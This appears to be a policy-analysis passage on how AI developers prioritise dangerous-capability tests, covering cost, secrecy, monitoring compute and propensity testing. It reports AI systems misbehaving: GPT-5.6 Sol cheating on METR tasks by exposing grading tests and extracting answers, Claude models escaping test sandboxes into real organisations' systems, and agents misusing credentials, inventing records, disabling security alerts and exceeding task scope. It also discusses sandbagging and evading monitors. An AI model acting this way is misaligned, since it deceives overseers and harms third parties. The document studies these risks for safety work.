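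False alarms reduce a test's value most in domains where the developer would otherwise go without safeguards, whereas misses do so where it would otherwise apply them. The test in the last row flags every dangerous model and half of the safe ones, so after an alarm the chance of danger is only 9.5%. With $100 million at stake, that is slightly too low to justify safeguards, so the developer would ignore the alarm. With $1 billion at stake, the test is valuable because a clean result proves the model is safe, which lets the developer skip the safeguards and save $10 million.

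These calculations need the probability of danger and the test's error rate, and nobody has either number. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that capability tests cannot measure risk by themselves and that developers have little guidance on how to use test results in a risk model. Testers could measure the error rate directly only if they had a set of models already known to be dangerous. The paper also lists as an open problem how to make such decisions when uncertainty is high and many effects are hard to quantify.

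Even without the numbers, a team can write down what it would do after a good result and after a bad one. If it would do the same thing either way, the test has no value for that decision.

### Starting from the decision

The most direct proposal for choosing evaluations this way comes from staff of Pattern Labs, an AI security company. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends that, before building an evaluation, designers specify which decisions depend on it, whether its result will be the only evidence, and whether experts will interpret the result or software will turn it into a verdict. Designers then choose threat models and specific scenarios, identify the abilities that would make a critical difference to an attacker, and set the level at which each becomes dangerous.

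Gekker and colleagues illustrate this with an official who must decide whether to allow the release of an AI system that might help software developers attack critical infrastructure. The official cares only about the next year and one jurisdiction, so the team can drop the nuclear scenario if there are no nuclear plants there. The official is also worried only about insiders, who already work at the infrastructure, can program, and know the network. Testing whether the AI system can teach programming or research the target from outside would therefore not affect the decision. That leaves the ability to move between systems inside the network while running malicious code. One possible threshold is doing this without detection by standard security software.

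They add that a capability threshold should be convenient to measure, closely related to the threat, and easy to resolve, meaning that experts who see the results should agree on whether the model has crossed it. Experts will disagree about where to put the threshold, but this does much less harm while they are designing the test than when a release depends on the answer.

The proposal has not yet been tested experimentally, and it works only within a domain, so it can't be used to decide whether a good cybersecurity test should come before a good biology test. To help with that decision, a team can divide the value of information from each test by the specialist time the test needs. For example, a cybersecurity test worth $9 million that takes six weeks would return $1.5 million a week, while a biology test worth $4.5 million that takes four weeks would return about $1.1 million a week.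 No developer seems to have published such a comparison, and a real one would have wide margins of error.

### Value beyond the next release

The only decision considered so far is whether to put safeguards on one model. Some tests are useless for that decision but help with later ones. For example, a developer needs to know when to start building safeguards that take a year to finish. OpenAI says it will start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal finding, and it can only predict that if it has been measuring weaker models.

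Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model testing as an early-warning system. They place AI systems on a scale of danger from 0 to 10, with a threshold at 5, and give the tests at each level a sensitivity, the rate at which they detect that a system has reached it. The chance of never noticing that AI has crossed the threshold, even after it reaches the top of the scale, is:

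chance of missing = e^−(k₁w₁ + k₂w₂ + …)

Here each w is the width of a band of the scale above the threshold, and each k is the sensitivity of the tests in that band. If the sensitivity is 0.5 in every band, the chance of missing the crossing is e^−2.5, or about 8%. If testers run short of resources and the sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, the chance of a miss rises to e^−0.9, or 41%. Making the tests below level 6 four times as sensitive reduces that chance to about 9%. If the threshold itself lies in the thinly tested region, the chance of missing it exceeds 80%.

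If testers put all their effort into the most dangerous levels of ability, they have a poor idea of how dangerous current systems are until one has already passed the threshold. Bova and colleagues recommend balancing tests near the current frontier of ability with harder ones. Their model uses purely illustrative numbers and assumes that tests never raise false alarms. They also warn that staff working to a deadline may dismiss an early warning as a false positive and then spend their remaining effort justifying the dismissal, which better tests would not prevent.

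People outside the developer can also use test results. Suppose ten electricity companies each have to decide whether to spend $10 million on protecting their networks against a new model, which has a 5% chance of being able to do $100 million of damage to each. A perfect test would be worth $4.5 million to each of them and $45 million in total, even if the developer had already chosen its own safeguards. A developer that counts only its own decisions would run too few of these tests, or keep the results private. The electricity companies would benefit only if they got the results early enough and in enough detail to act on them.

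Testing can also improve the tests. Bova and colleagues note that testers often have other goals, such as learning why systems are becoming more dangerous, predicting new sources of risk and finding ways to reduce them. These are benefits, but a team could claim them for almost any test, including one it runs out of habit. A reasonable check is to ask the team which later decision the data would inform and roughly when someone will make it.

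### Safeguards without proof

Developers sometimes apply safeguards before anyone has shown that a model needs them. OpenAI's governance framework describes how the company has treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. OpenAI did this for biology in July 2025.

Cybersecurity followed a year later. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) reports that the company concluded from a few days of internal tests on Astra and from expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical ability. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* adds that this finding was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical. The company nevertheless paused any work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements,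 and it continued its evaluations before making a final determination.

The worked example shows why it can be right to act before there is proof. Safeguards are the cheaper choice whenever the probability of danger exceeds their cost divided by the loss. If safeguards cost $10 million, that threshold is 1% for a $1 billion loss and 10% for a $100 million loss. "Cannot rule out" is therefore a sensible standard if it means that testing has not shown the probability to be below the threshold. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published such a threshold, so outsiders can't tell how much doubt is enough to justify safeguards.

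The standard also suits the tests developers have. OpenAI says some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them doesn't necessarily mean it has. A model that can't troubleshoot a simple laboratory procedure is unlikely to guide a novice through making a whole weapon, but one that can troubleshoot it may still fail at the later steps. Such a test resembles the one in the last row of the table, which never misses but often raises false alarms.

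Once a developer has applied safeguards on this basis, further tests of the same ability can only show that the safeguards were unnecessary. That can still be valuable, since safeguards inconvenience honest users, but the tests need to be better than before. An alarm from the over-sensitive test raises the chance of danger from 5% to 9.5%. With $1 billion at stake, a follow-up test would then have to catch about 90% of dangerous models, instead of 81%, before the developer could safely drop the safeguards.

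It will often make more sense to test something else, such as the safeguards. The example assumed that they work perfectly, and once a developer depends on them, that assumption becomes the most important thing to check. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can ask for more evidence about safeguards before it recommends a release. Testing for the next threshold up is also a good use of time. When a company already treats its models as able to help novices make known biological weapons, it is still an open question whether they can help an expert make a new one, and the answer would change what the company does.

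Uncertainty about whether a model has reached the Critical threshold matters more than uncertainty about whether it has reached High. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company should halt further development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards. Halting development of a model that turned out not to be Critical would be an expensive mistake, so OpenAI had good reason to keep testing Astra.

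There is a risk that "cannot rule out" becomes a substitute for testing. A tester who makes less effort can rule out less, and a developer might prefer a moderately expensive safeguard to a very expensive laboratory trial. This can be a good choice for the developer, but it leaves a gap in the trend data, and neither governments nor rival companies learn whether the model was dangerous.

### A measurement with three answers

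In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

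The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task ruled out. In one case, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests METR would use to grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, and the result depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts.

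| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Far beyond the range METR considers reliable |

None of these rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as success treats finding a loophole as doing the work. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. According to Transformer, the lowest time-horizon estimate puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks. A team that allocated its testing by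 time horizon would treat GPT-5.6 Sol as unremarkable under one rule and as the most urgent model to test under another.

METR said that none of the three figures was a robust measurement. It still judged the risk, using other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI abilities. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones at software and research tasks, and that it did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. The failed measurement mattered little here because the other evidence was enough to settle the decision. If the trend had put the model close to the threshold, METR would have needed a robust measurement.

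The judgement relied partly on information from OpenAI, which also had to approve METR's post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but notes that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on non-public information. METR advises the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

The cheating revealed something about what the model tends to do. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, and said it might worry more if future models showed much less of it, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A clean result could then mean either that a model doesn't cheat or that it hides its cheating. Ordinary benchmark errors also cause problems, but they don't usually get worse as the danger increases.

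### Should a domain have to be measurable?

OpenAI makes measurability a condition for putting a domain on its main list. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes as clear the company's reasons for leaving its Research Categories off that list.

The best argument for the condition is that a bad test can be worse than none. In the example with $1 billion at stake, the test that catches 70% of dangerous models is worth nothing to a developer that understands its weakness. But if the developer takes a clean result as proof of safety and drops the safeguards, its expected loss rises from $10 million to $15.35 million. Staff under pressure to release a model are likely to make that mistake, and so are readers of a report that lists the domain as "tested". The condition also stops a company from promising to measure something on every release when it doesn't know how.

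However, a domain can fail the measurability condition only because researchers haven't studied it enough. OpenAI moved long-range autonomy and autonomous replication off its main list because the threat models for them were "not yet sufficiently mature", a reason that concerns the state of the research. The gap between domains could also widen over time. Domains with good tests get regular testing, which produces better tests and more specialists, while the others have to compete for research money without a commitment to support them.

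*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) compares the framework with a catalogue of AI risks compiled at MIT and finds that OpenAI requests evaluation of only a small minority of these risks and requires evaluation of none. This is weak evidence against the measurability condition in particular, because a count gives minor and catastrophic risks equal weight, and the severity criterion alone would exclude many of the risks in the catalogue.

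A more telling objection is that OpenAI treats doubt in opposite ways at two stages. Within a tracked domain, the company applies safeguards if it can't tell whether a model is dangerous. When it decides which domains to track, the same doubt is a reason to leave a domain out. The difference could be defended on the grounds that safeguards need a specific threat to protect against, but the company's own list shows that it can plan a response without a mature test. If a model turns out to be able to help with nuclear threats, for example, OpenAI suggests heightening safeguards in consultation with the US government. But for autonomous replication, its only suggested response is to create a Tracked Category, which has to be measurable.

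The condition also leaves out the value of making a domain measurable, which can be estimated as a value of information. Suppose that the best available test for a $1 billion danger catches 70% of dangerous models, so it is worth nothing, and that a research project could raise this to 90%. Each use of the improved test would be worth $4.55 million, or $45.5 million over ten releases with the same 5% chance of danger. A budget that pays only for tests that already work would never fund the project, even though with only a 20% chance of success it would be worth about $9 million on average, as much as a perfect test of one model in the closest case above.

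By May 2026 OpenAI had partly moved away from the condition in its dealings with regulators. Its governance framework sets three risk tiers for loss of control, though it labels them exploratory except where they concern self-improvement. In the highest tier, a model is so stealthy that monitoring it "cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control". Testers can't expect to confirm directly that a model has reached that tier. They would have to rely on tests of weaker models and of the separate abilities that lead up to that tier, and decide in advance how much doubt is enough to act on.

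## Cost, security clearance and scarce expertise

Even when testers know how to measure a danger, the test may cost too much, take too long or need people they can't hire. Neither OpenAI nor Meta includes cost among its criteria, so these limits influence which domains get tested without any published rule on how much weight they should get.

### What the tests cost

Most published prices are for automated tests of general ability, but they show how quickly costs rise as tests become more realistic. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) lists prices for single evaluations, several of which involve agents (models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps).

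| Test | What one evaluation involves | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| HELM (2022) | One model answers questions in 42 scenarios | $85 to $10,926 in fees |
| GAIA | One agent attempts a set of general assistant tasks | $8 to $2,829 |
| RE-Bench | One agent attempts seven AI research tasks | $140 to $840 |
| MLE-Bench | One agent enters 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | One agent tries to replicate 20 research papers | About $9,500 |

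RE-Bench, MLE-Bench and PaperBench all test skills used in AI research, so their combined cost gives a rough estimate of what it costs to assess the self-improvement domain. Running all three once costs about $15,500, and running them eight times costs about $125,000.

Testers need to repeat runs because agents perform inconsistently. On one customer-service benchmark, an agent's score can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when it has to succeed eight times in a row. Testers looking for dangerous abilities worry instead about occasional successes, which are easy to miss. If a model can carry out an attack in one attempt out of ten, a single attempt misses the ability 90% of the time, and eight attempts still miss it 43% of the time.

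Researchers have cut the cost of question-set benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 by running a small subset of the questions, which usually ranks models in nearly the same order as the full set. They have reduced the cost of agent benchmarks by a factor of only 2 to 3.5, and no general method exists for cutting the cost of tests in which the agent has to train other models. These methods preserve the ranking of models, which is less useful to a developer that wants to know whether one model has crossed a threshold.

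Comparing a model with people adds a large cost, though testers pay it only once per benchmark. RE-Bench's human baseline took 71 attempts by experts, each lasting up to eight hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, the experts' time would cost up to $57,000, nearly 70 times the cost of the most expensive AI pass.

Nobody seems to have published a price for expert red-teaming or for a cyber range, an artificial network that a model tries to break into. Anthropic had 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests to review in July 2026, which gives some idea of the scale. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026) reports a cost of about $40,000 for 21,730 runs of general agent tasks, or $1.84 each. At that price, Anthropic's runs would have cost about $260,000, but hacking tasks could easily take longer than the leaderboard's average task.

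The only budget divided by domain that seems to be public comes from the European Union, whose AI Office hired contractors to help it assess general-purpose models. SamuelK (2025), in *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, gives the amounts:

| Contract | Budget |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | €2 million |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | €1.8 million |
| Loss of control | €1.8 million |
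| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million |
| Social risks such as discrimination | €1.2 million |
| Software for testing agents | €1.08 million |

The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice describes similar work for all five risk contracts, including risk modelling, new private tests and, on request, red-teaming and uplift studies. The largest contract is worth less than twice the smallest, but the costs of the tests differ by much more. For example, the eight-week laboratory trial in biology needed almost 24,000 hours of participants' time at full attendance. At an assumed €20 an hour, that time alone would cost about €480,000, more than a quarter of the value of a contract that has to cover four kinds of weapon.

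These sums are small for a developer. Eight repeats of the leaderboard's agent benchmarks would cost $320,000, which is less than 1% of the cost of training a frontier model. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts that cost at $50 million to $100 million. Academic groups and government institutes are more likely to run out of money. Some of their spending also duplicates others' work, because developers, academics and auditors often run the same benchmark on the same model without sharing the detailed results.

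### Too few people and too little time

GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, written by one of the laboratory trial's researchers, argues that the main barrier to more trials is a shortage of talent rather than cost, and that people who are very good at running operations are especially needed. It suggests pooling resources to build dedicated teams. If that is right, extra money for biology would produce few new trials until someone trained the staff.

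The same few organisations appear repeatedly in this work. SecureBio (2026) announced that it would develop biological threat evaluations for the European Commission, after winning a similar contract from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It also helped develop question sets that OpenAI and Meta use. Two governments and at least two developers therefore depend partly on one group's ideas about what to test, though this doesn't prove that nobody else could do the work.

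An institution's existing staff also influence which domains it can cover. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, the AI Office's safety unit has more than 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Such a unit can check a contractor's tests much more easily in cybersecurity than in virology.

Time is a separate limit because more money speeds up only some assessments. Shared software let the leaderboard's researchers cut agent evaluations from weeks to hours by running hundreds of machines at once, but nobody can speed up cell culture that way. An outside team that gets a model a few weeks before release therefore can't complete a laboratory trial, however large its budget.

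### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a domain that practical obstacles helped to move. In April 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks from its main list to its Research Categories. It gave two kinds of reason:

- **Secrecy.** Basic information about weapon design is public, but the knowledge needed to build a working weapon is extensive and classified. With legal controls on information and equipment as well, OpenAI concluded that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context".
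- **Physical barriers.** A weapon needs fissile material, specialised equipment and ballistics, none of which a chatbot can supply.

In the same passage, OpenAI wrote that nuclear risks were likely to be of "substantially greater severity" and that it would therefore prioritise research on them. The comparison seems to be with radiological weapons, mentioned shortly before, and not with biology or cybersecurity, so OpenAI does not appear to be admitting that it demoted its most severe risk. The demotion is still awkward, because a domain where the harm would be enormous lost its guaranteed place in the tests before each release.

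OpenAI's two reasons support different conclusions. If physical barriers make AI advice nearly useless, testing the domain would prevent little harm. Suppose a group has one chance in 10,000 of obtaining fissile material, and a model raises its chance of designing a working weapon from 10% to 100%. The group's chance of success then rises from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000, so the lack of material still stops almost every attempt. But if the weapon would kill 100,000 people, the model adds nine expected deaths per attempt, which is not negligible. The barrier also wouldn't stop a state that already has the material.

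Secrecy, by contrast, only makes the risk hard for a private company to study; it doesn't show that the risk is small. OpenAI didn't say how much weight it gave each reason. It still builds safeguards against questions about building weapons and tests whether its models refuse them. Those tests are worthwhile, but they reveal little about what a model could do for someone who got around the refusals.

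Anthropic faced the same secrecy and went to the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the agency's experts had been testing Claude 3 Sonnet since April 2024. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. By June the company had a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the pilot had to expand to include it.

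Anthropic says the joint work on safeguards began after a year of this testing. The NNSA compiled a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote it at a classification level that could be shared with Anthropic, which used it to build a classifier, a system that labels conversations automatically. Anthropic couldn't hand over its users' conversations, so the two sides tested the classifier on hundreds of artificial prompts based on examples from the NNSA.

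In that test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of its labels were correct. Those three figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, so the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 4%. Almost all real conversations are harmless, so even a much lower rate would produce many false alarms. When Anthropic applied the classifier to some of Claude's traffic, it wrongly flagged discussions of events in the Middle East, which a further automated review cleared.

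The partnership shows that a company could test this domain despite the secrecy, but needed a government partner, a secure environment and a good deal of patience. Anthropic describes how well the resulting classifier works but not what the NNSA's experts managed to get from Claude. Other developers therefore can't use the work to decide whether their own models are dangerous, although Anthropic did offer to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) dates the announcement to August 2025, four months after OpenAI's decision, but the testing had begun a year before that decision.

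The number of people with both the clearance and the skill to test AI models for nuclear knowledge doesn't seem to be public. It is presumably small, and a developer can't increase it by offering higher salaries, because governments decide who gets a clearance.

### Legal and safety limits in biology and chemistry

Treaties ban the development of biological and chemical weapons, so researchers can't recruit novices and directly test whether a model helps them make one. They have to use harmless stand-ins, such as the laboratory trial's five tasks, and better funding can't remove the uncertainty about how well success at those tasks predicts success with a weapon.

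Studies that use stand-ins also need precautions. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) notes that researchers must observe participants directly, both to collect data and to keep them safe, and that studies need approval from a body that protects human subjects. It estimates that designing a protocol, getting approval, running the experiment and interpreting the results could take weeks to months. It also predicts that most participants will be college students, who are likely to be motivated and already used to AI systems. These students may be poor substitutes for either a clumsy novice or a trained chemist.

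Testers can reduce the delay by getting approval for a general protocol before they know which model they will test. They can also save time by relying on cheap tests between occasional large trials, as OpenAI plans to do, but those tests might stop being good predictors as models change.

### New demands on the same resources in 2026

Since the summer of 2026, supervising models has taken more of the computing power and engineering time that testing also needs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the compute used for its new monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors, with large differences between workloads. Inference compute is the processing power used to run a model, as opposed to training it. Constantin overstated this share by calling it a fifth of the machine, because OpenAI doesn't monitor everything it runs.

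This monitoring directly increases the computing power needed for testing, because OpenAI requires it for all evaluations that involve tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If monitoring adds 20% to the computing power each test uses, a team with a fixed amount can run about 17% fewer tests. OpenAI later extended monitoring to Astra's customers whenever the model uses tools, which it says comes at "significant compute cost".

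*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a 2026 paper, illustrates how much compute monitoring could take. It assumes a developer that uses 50% of its compute to build stronger models, 45% to serve customers and 5% for safety research. Monitoring all customer traffic at a 20% overhead would take 9% of this developer's total compute, nearly twice the safety research budget. OpenAI monitors only some of its customer traffic, but the example shows why it matters whether the compute for monitoring comes from the safety budget or the customers' share.

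OpenAI previously saved compute by monitoring only the work it considered riskiest. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said monitoring wasn't running on the model that broke into Hugging Face because the company had underestimated what the model could do. Testers who ration effort by expected danger can make the same mistake, since they also have to guess which models and domains are dangerous before testing them.

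Engineers also became scarce. In August, a significant number of OpenAI's Astra workloads were still waiting for staff to move them to more secure environments, and the company gave priority to safety and alignment work. This is one of the few published rules for ordering such work.

On 23 July 2026, Anthropic began checking records of its cybersecurity evaluations and found signs that Claude had reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed. It temporarily stopped all cyber evaluations that day, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026). It then found that a misconfiguration at an outside testing partner had let Claude models break into the systems of three real organisations.

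Internal tests resumed after a brief pause, but external tests of unreleased models stopped for "several weeks", according to Reuters. Anthropic announced on 31 August that the external tests had resumed, so the halt lasted at most 39 days. The tests stopped because Anthropic couldn't run them safely, and neither the severity of cyberattacks nor the quality of the tests changed during that time.

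The tests now cost more to run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers who use models with reduced cyber safeguards to seal the test environment and check it before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model try to escape under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sealed environment, and to monitor every run as it happens. Testers must also confirm that each task is solvable, because a model that can't finish a task often looks for a way round it outside the permitted area. These requirements are sensible, but a small organisation may find it easier to test something else. Containment costs will probably keep rising in cybersecurity, because models that are better at hacking are harder to test safely.

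### When cost is a good reason

A team can properly account for specialist time by dividing each test's expected benefit by the time it needs, as the previous section described. This can reverse a ranking. Suppose a nuclear study would prevent ten expected deaths and take 50 weeks of work, while a cybersecurity study would prevent four and take four weeks. The nuclear study prevents more deaths in total, but the cybersecurity study prevents five times as many per week of work, so a team short of time should do it first.

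Comparing two studies as alternatives makes sense only if they need the same resource. A weapons physicist with a security clearance can't do a virologist's work, so dropping a nuclear study wouldn't make an extra biology trial possible. Computing power, engineers and money can move between domains. A team therefore needs to know which resource is limiting it before it can tell what other work a test would displace.

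Without this comparison, cost determines priorities by default. OpenAI's point about physical barriers belongs in the comparison because it concerns how much harm tests for nuclear risk could prevent. Its point about secrecy concerns who can do the testing, and a government laboratory with cleared staff wouldn't face that obstacle. If secrecy was the main reason for giving the domain a lower priority, finding a different tester would have been a better response.

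Looking at one release at a time also makes setup time seem prohibitive. Suppose a secure testing arrangement takes 50 weeks to set up and two weeks to use on each model. Testing one model takes 52 weeks, but testing ten takes 70, or seven weeks each. A developer that asked before every release whether nuclear testing was worth 52 weeks might reject it for all ten models, even if it would have accepted seven weeks per model.

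A developer that can't afford to test a domain could publish its estimate of the harm, what prevented the test and what it would take to remove that obstacle. Others who don't face the same obstacle could then decide whether to run the test, and the developer would have a reason to reconsider when the cost fell.

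## Dividing effort between misuse and loss of control

Most of the tests described so far measure what a person could do with a model's help. Loss of control also depends on what a model does when nobody has asked it to cause harm, which requires different tests. Both kinds of testing use some of the same scarce resources, so a developer has to decide how much of each to do.

The expected number of serious loss-of-control incidents can be written as a chain, like the one for attacks:

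serious incidents = tasks × chance of overstepping × chance of success × chance that nobody stops it

Overstepping here means taking a harmful step that nobody authorised. A model's propensity is how often it oversteps, and how often it then succeeds depends on its capability. Misuse risk also depends on the chance of success, but it involves a person's intent instead of the model's propensity.

In an invented example, a developer's agents carry out a million tasks a month, and its safeguards miss 1% of the oversteps that would otherwise succeed. Assessors know only that the model oversteps in between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 tasks.

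| | Chance that an overstep succeeds | Incidents a month, lowest propensity | Incidents a month, highest propensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 1 in 100,000 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
| Able model | 1 in 2 | 0.05 | 5 |

Even at the highest propensity, the weak model would cause one incident in about 830 years, so the developer doesn't need to know how often it oversteps. For the capable model, the same uncertainty gives a range from one incident every 20 months to five a month. A capability test can therefore clear a model only while it is too weak to do serious harm.

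A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggested that developers could argue that the systems of the time were incapable of catastrophic harm, but for much more capable systems they would have to argue that the safeguards work or that the system will not use its abilities harmfully.

Propensity also matters in misuse, since it includes how readily a model refuses dangerous requests. But an attacker can keep trying until the model complies, so testers have to assume that someone is trying to get around its refusals. In loss of control, an ordinary user's routine task may be enough to trigger the harm.

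### The case for testing capability first

One capability test can inform assessments of both misuse and loss of control. A model that can find and exploit security flaws is more useful to criminals and harder to contain. This overlap is largest in cybersecurity and much smaller in biology, where a laboratory trial with novices measures what people achieve and provides almost no evidence about a model acting alone.

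Capability is also easier to establish than propensity. If a model succeeds at a task half the time, four attempts have a 94% chance of including a success, and one success is enough to show the ability. A propensity can matter even when it is very rare. If a model oversteps once in 100,000 tasks, 1,000 test runs have a 99% chance of showing nothing. To be 95% confident that the rate is below that level, testers need about 300,000 runs with no oversteps. At the $1.84 a run mentioned in the previous section, that would cost about $550,000.

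The result might not last, either. A model's tendencies can change with its instructions, its tools and each further round of training, so testers might have to start again after a major update. Ability is more stable, although better elicitation can reveal more of it later.

Models may also recognise tests and behave differently in them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that, unexpectedly, models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. The tests therefore made these models look worse than they were. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. These results suggest that propensity tests are more reliable for comparing models than for deciding whether one model is safe enough. Test recognition is a weaker reason to favour capability tests than it may seem, because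 sandbagging can spoil those tests too.

Meta's 2026 framework assesses capability first. For loss of control, it begins with fairly simple tasks, such as software work that would take a professional two hours or more. Models that fail these tasks need no specific safeguards against loss of control, while those that pass go on to harder, more realistic tests that also examine their tendencies.

### The case for testing propensity now

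Meta's order makes sense, but the leading models have probably passed its first stage. METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was a time horizon of 11.3 hours, more than five times the length of Meta's two-hour tasks. The comparison isn't exact, because METR's figure is for tasks the model completes half the time, while Meta requires consistent success. Still, if nearly every leading model passes the screen, it no longer helps decide which of them need propensity tests.

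The standards after the screen look lenient. Meta gives two examples: a score of at least 40% on MASK (a test of honesty) and a score of at most 50% on a test of misalignment in agents. If the second score is the share of cases in which an agent misbehaves, a model could misbehave in half of them and still pass. Meta says it may revise both figures as its methods mature.

Anthropic has tried to argue that a model is safe without relying on its inability to cause harm. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. The analysis took six months, needed information from hundreds of people and examined nine representative pathways to catastrophic harm. It found that current models could already do "a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitored them. Safety arguments are usually divided into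 those based on capability (the model can't cause the harm), alignment (its aims are acceptable) and control (safeguards would work even if its aims weren't acceptable). Bowman also concluded that this division was inadequate for today's models.

The best reason to test propensity (what a model tends to do) now is that the result can change a decision. After OpenAI concluded that Astra's hacking ability was Critical, another test of that ability would probably not have changed its safeguards. By contrast, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links to a report that OpenAI will not release its next Astra model because the agent did not stay within the scope of its tasks, which is a finding about propensity.

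No single method measures propensity well. OpenAI combines three, each of which covers some of the others' gaps:

- Fixed tests of known failures, such as getting round restrictions or misleading users, make it easy to compare one model with the next. They may miss failures that nobody has thought of.
- Monitoring real work inside the company can catch unexpected behaviour. But rare failures may take a long time to appear, and a safeguard that blocks an action also prevents researchers from learning what would have happened next.
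- Automated auditors search for situations in which a model misbehaves. They have found models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user. They can show that a failure is possible, but a deliberate search for failures doesn't show how often they happen in ordinary use.

A model can have a harmful propensity without hostile aims. In one case OpenAI disclosed, an agent disabled security alerts because it interpreted an instruction not to send Slack messages as covering them. Testers who looked only for deception or a desire for power would miss cases like this, so counting harmful actions whatever their cause is safer.

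### How loss of control entered the frameworks

Neither Meta's first framework, from 3 February 2025, nor OpenAI's April 2025 framework included loss of control as a domain. OpenAI tracked AI self-improvement but placed the other related abilities in its Research Categories. In effect, both companies committed to routine testing mainly for misuse.

Meta added loss of control as a full domain on 7 April 2026. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework, which makes loss of control one of four categories of systemic risk and divides it into three tiers. OpenAI mostly calls the lowest tier exploratory. In that tier, a model can complete complex tasks but is not close to expert level, and it deceives only in narrow situations when heavily prompted. In the middle tier, a model is about as good as an expert at sustained work and can reliably evade several ways of detecting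 misbehaviour.

These tiers mostly describe abilities, so two models with the same skills would fall into the same tier even if one overstepped a hundred times as often. This works for a first screen, but a developer still has to consider propensity when deciding what safeguards the model needs.

OpenAI's emphasis changed after the summer's incidents. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, the company argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it try tasks and rewarding good results. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration, because it is harder to argue rigorously about the behaviour of new models than about that of aircraft or nuclear plants.

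By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced a safety-case process that requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, the documentation must cover alignment training, isolation and monitoring. A colleague then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and any senior reviewer can veto the run.

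This probably affects the division of effort more than the new tiers do. OpenAI's High threshold requires safeguards against misuse before release, while the new process requires evidence about behaviour while the model is still in training. Both requirements fit Meta's view that catastrophic misuse would come mostly through models outsiders can use, while loss of control is about as likely with any type of deployment, including use inside the company.

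On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, written with its chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before building more powerful systems. The proposal builds on a 22 November essay by Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

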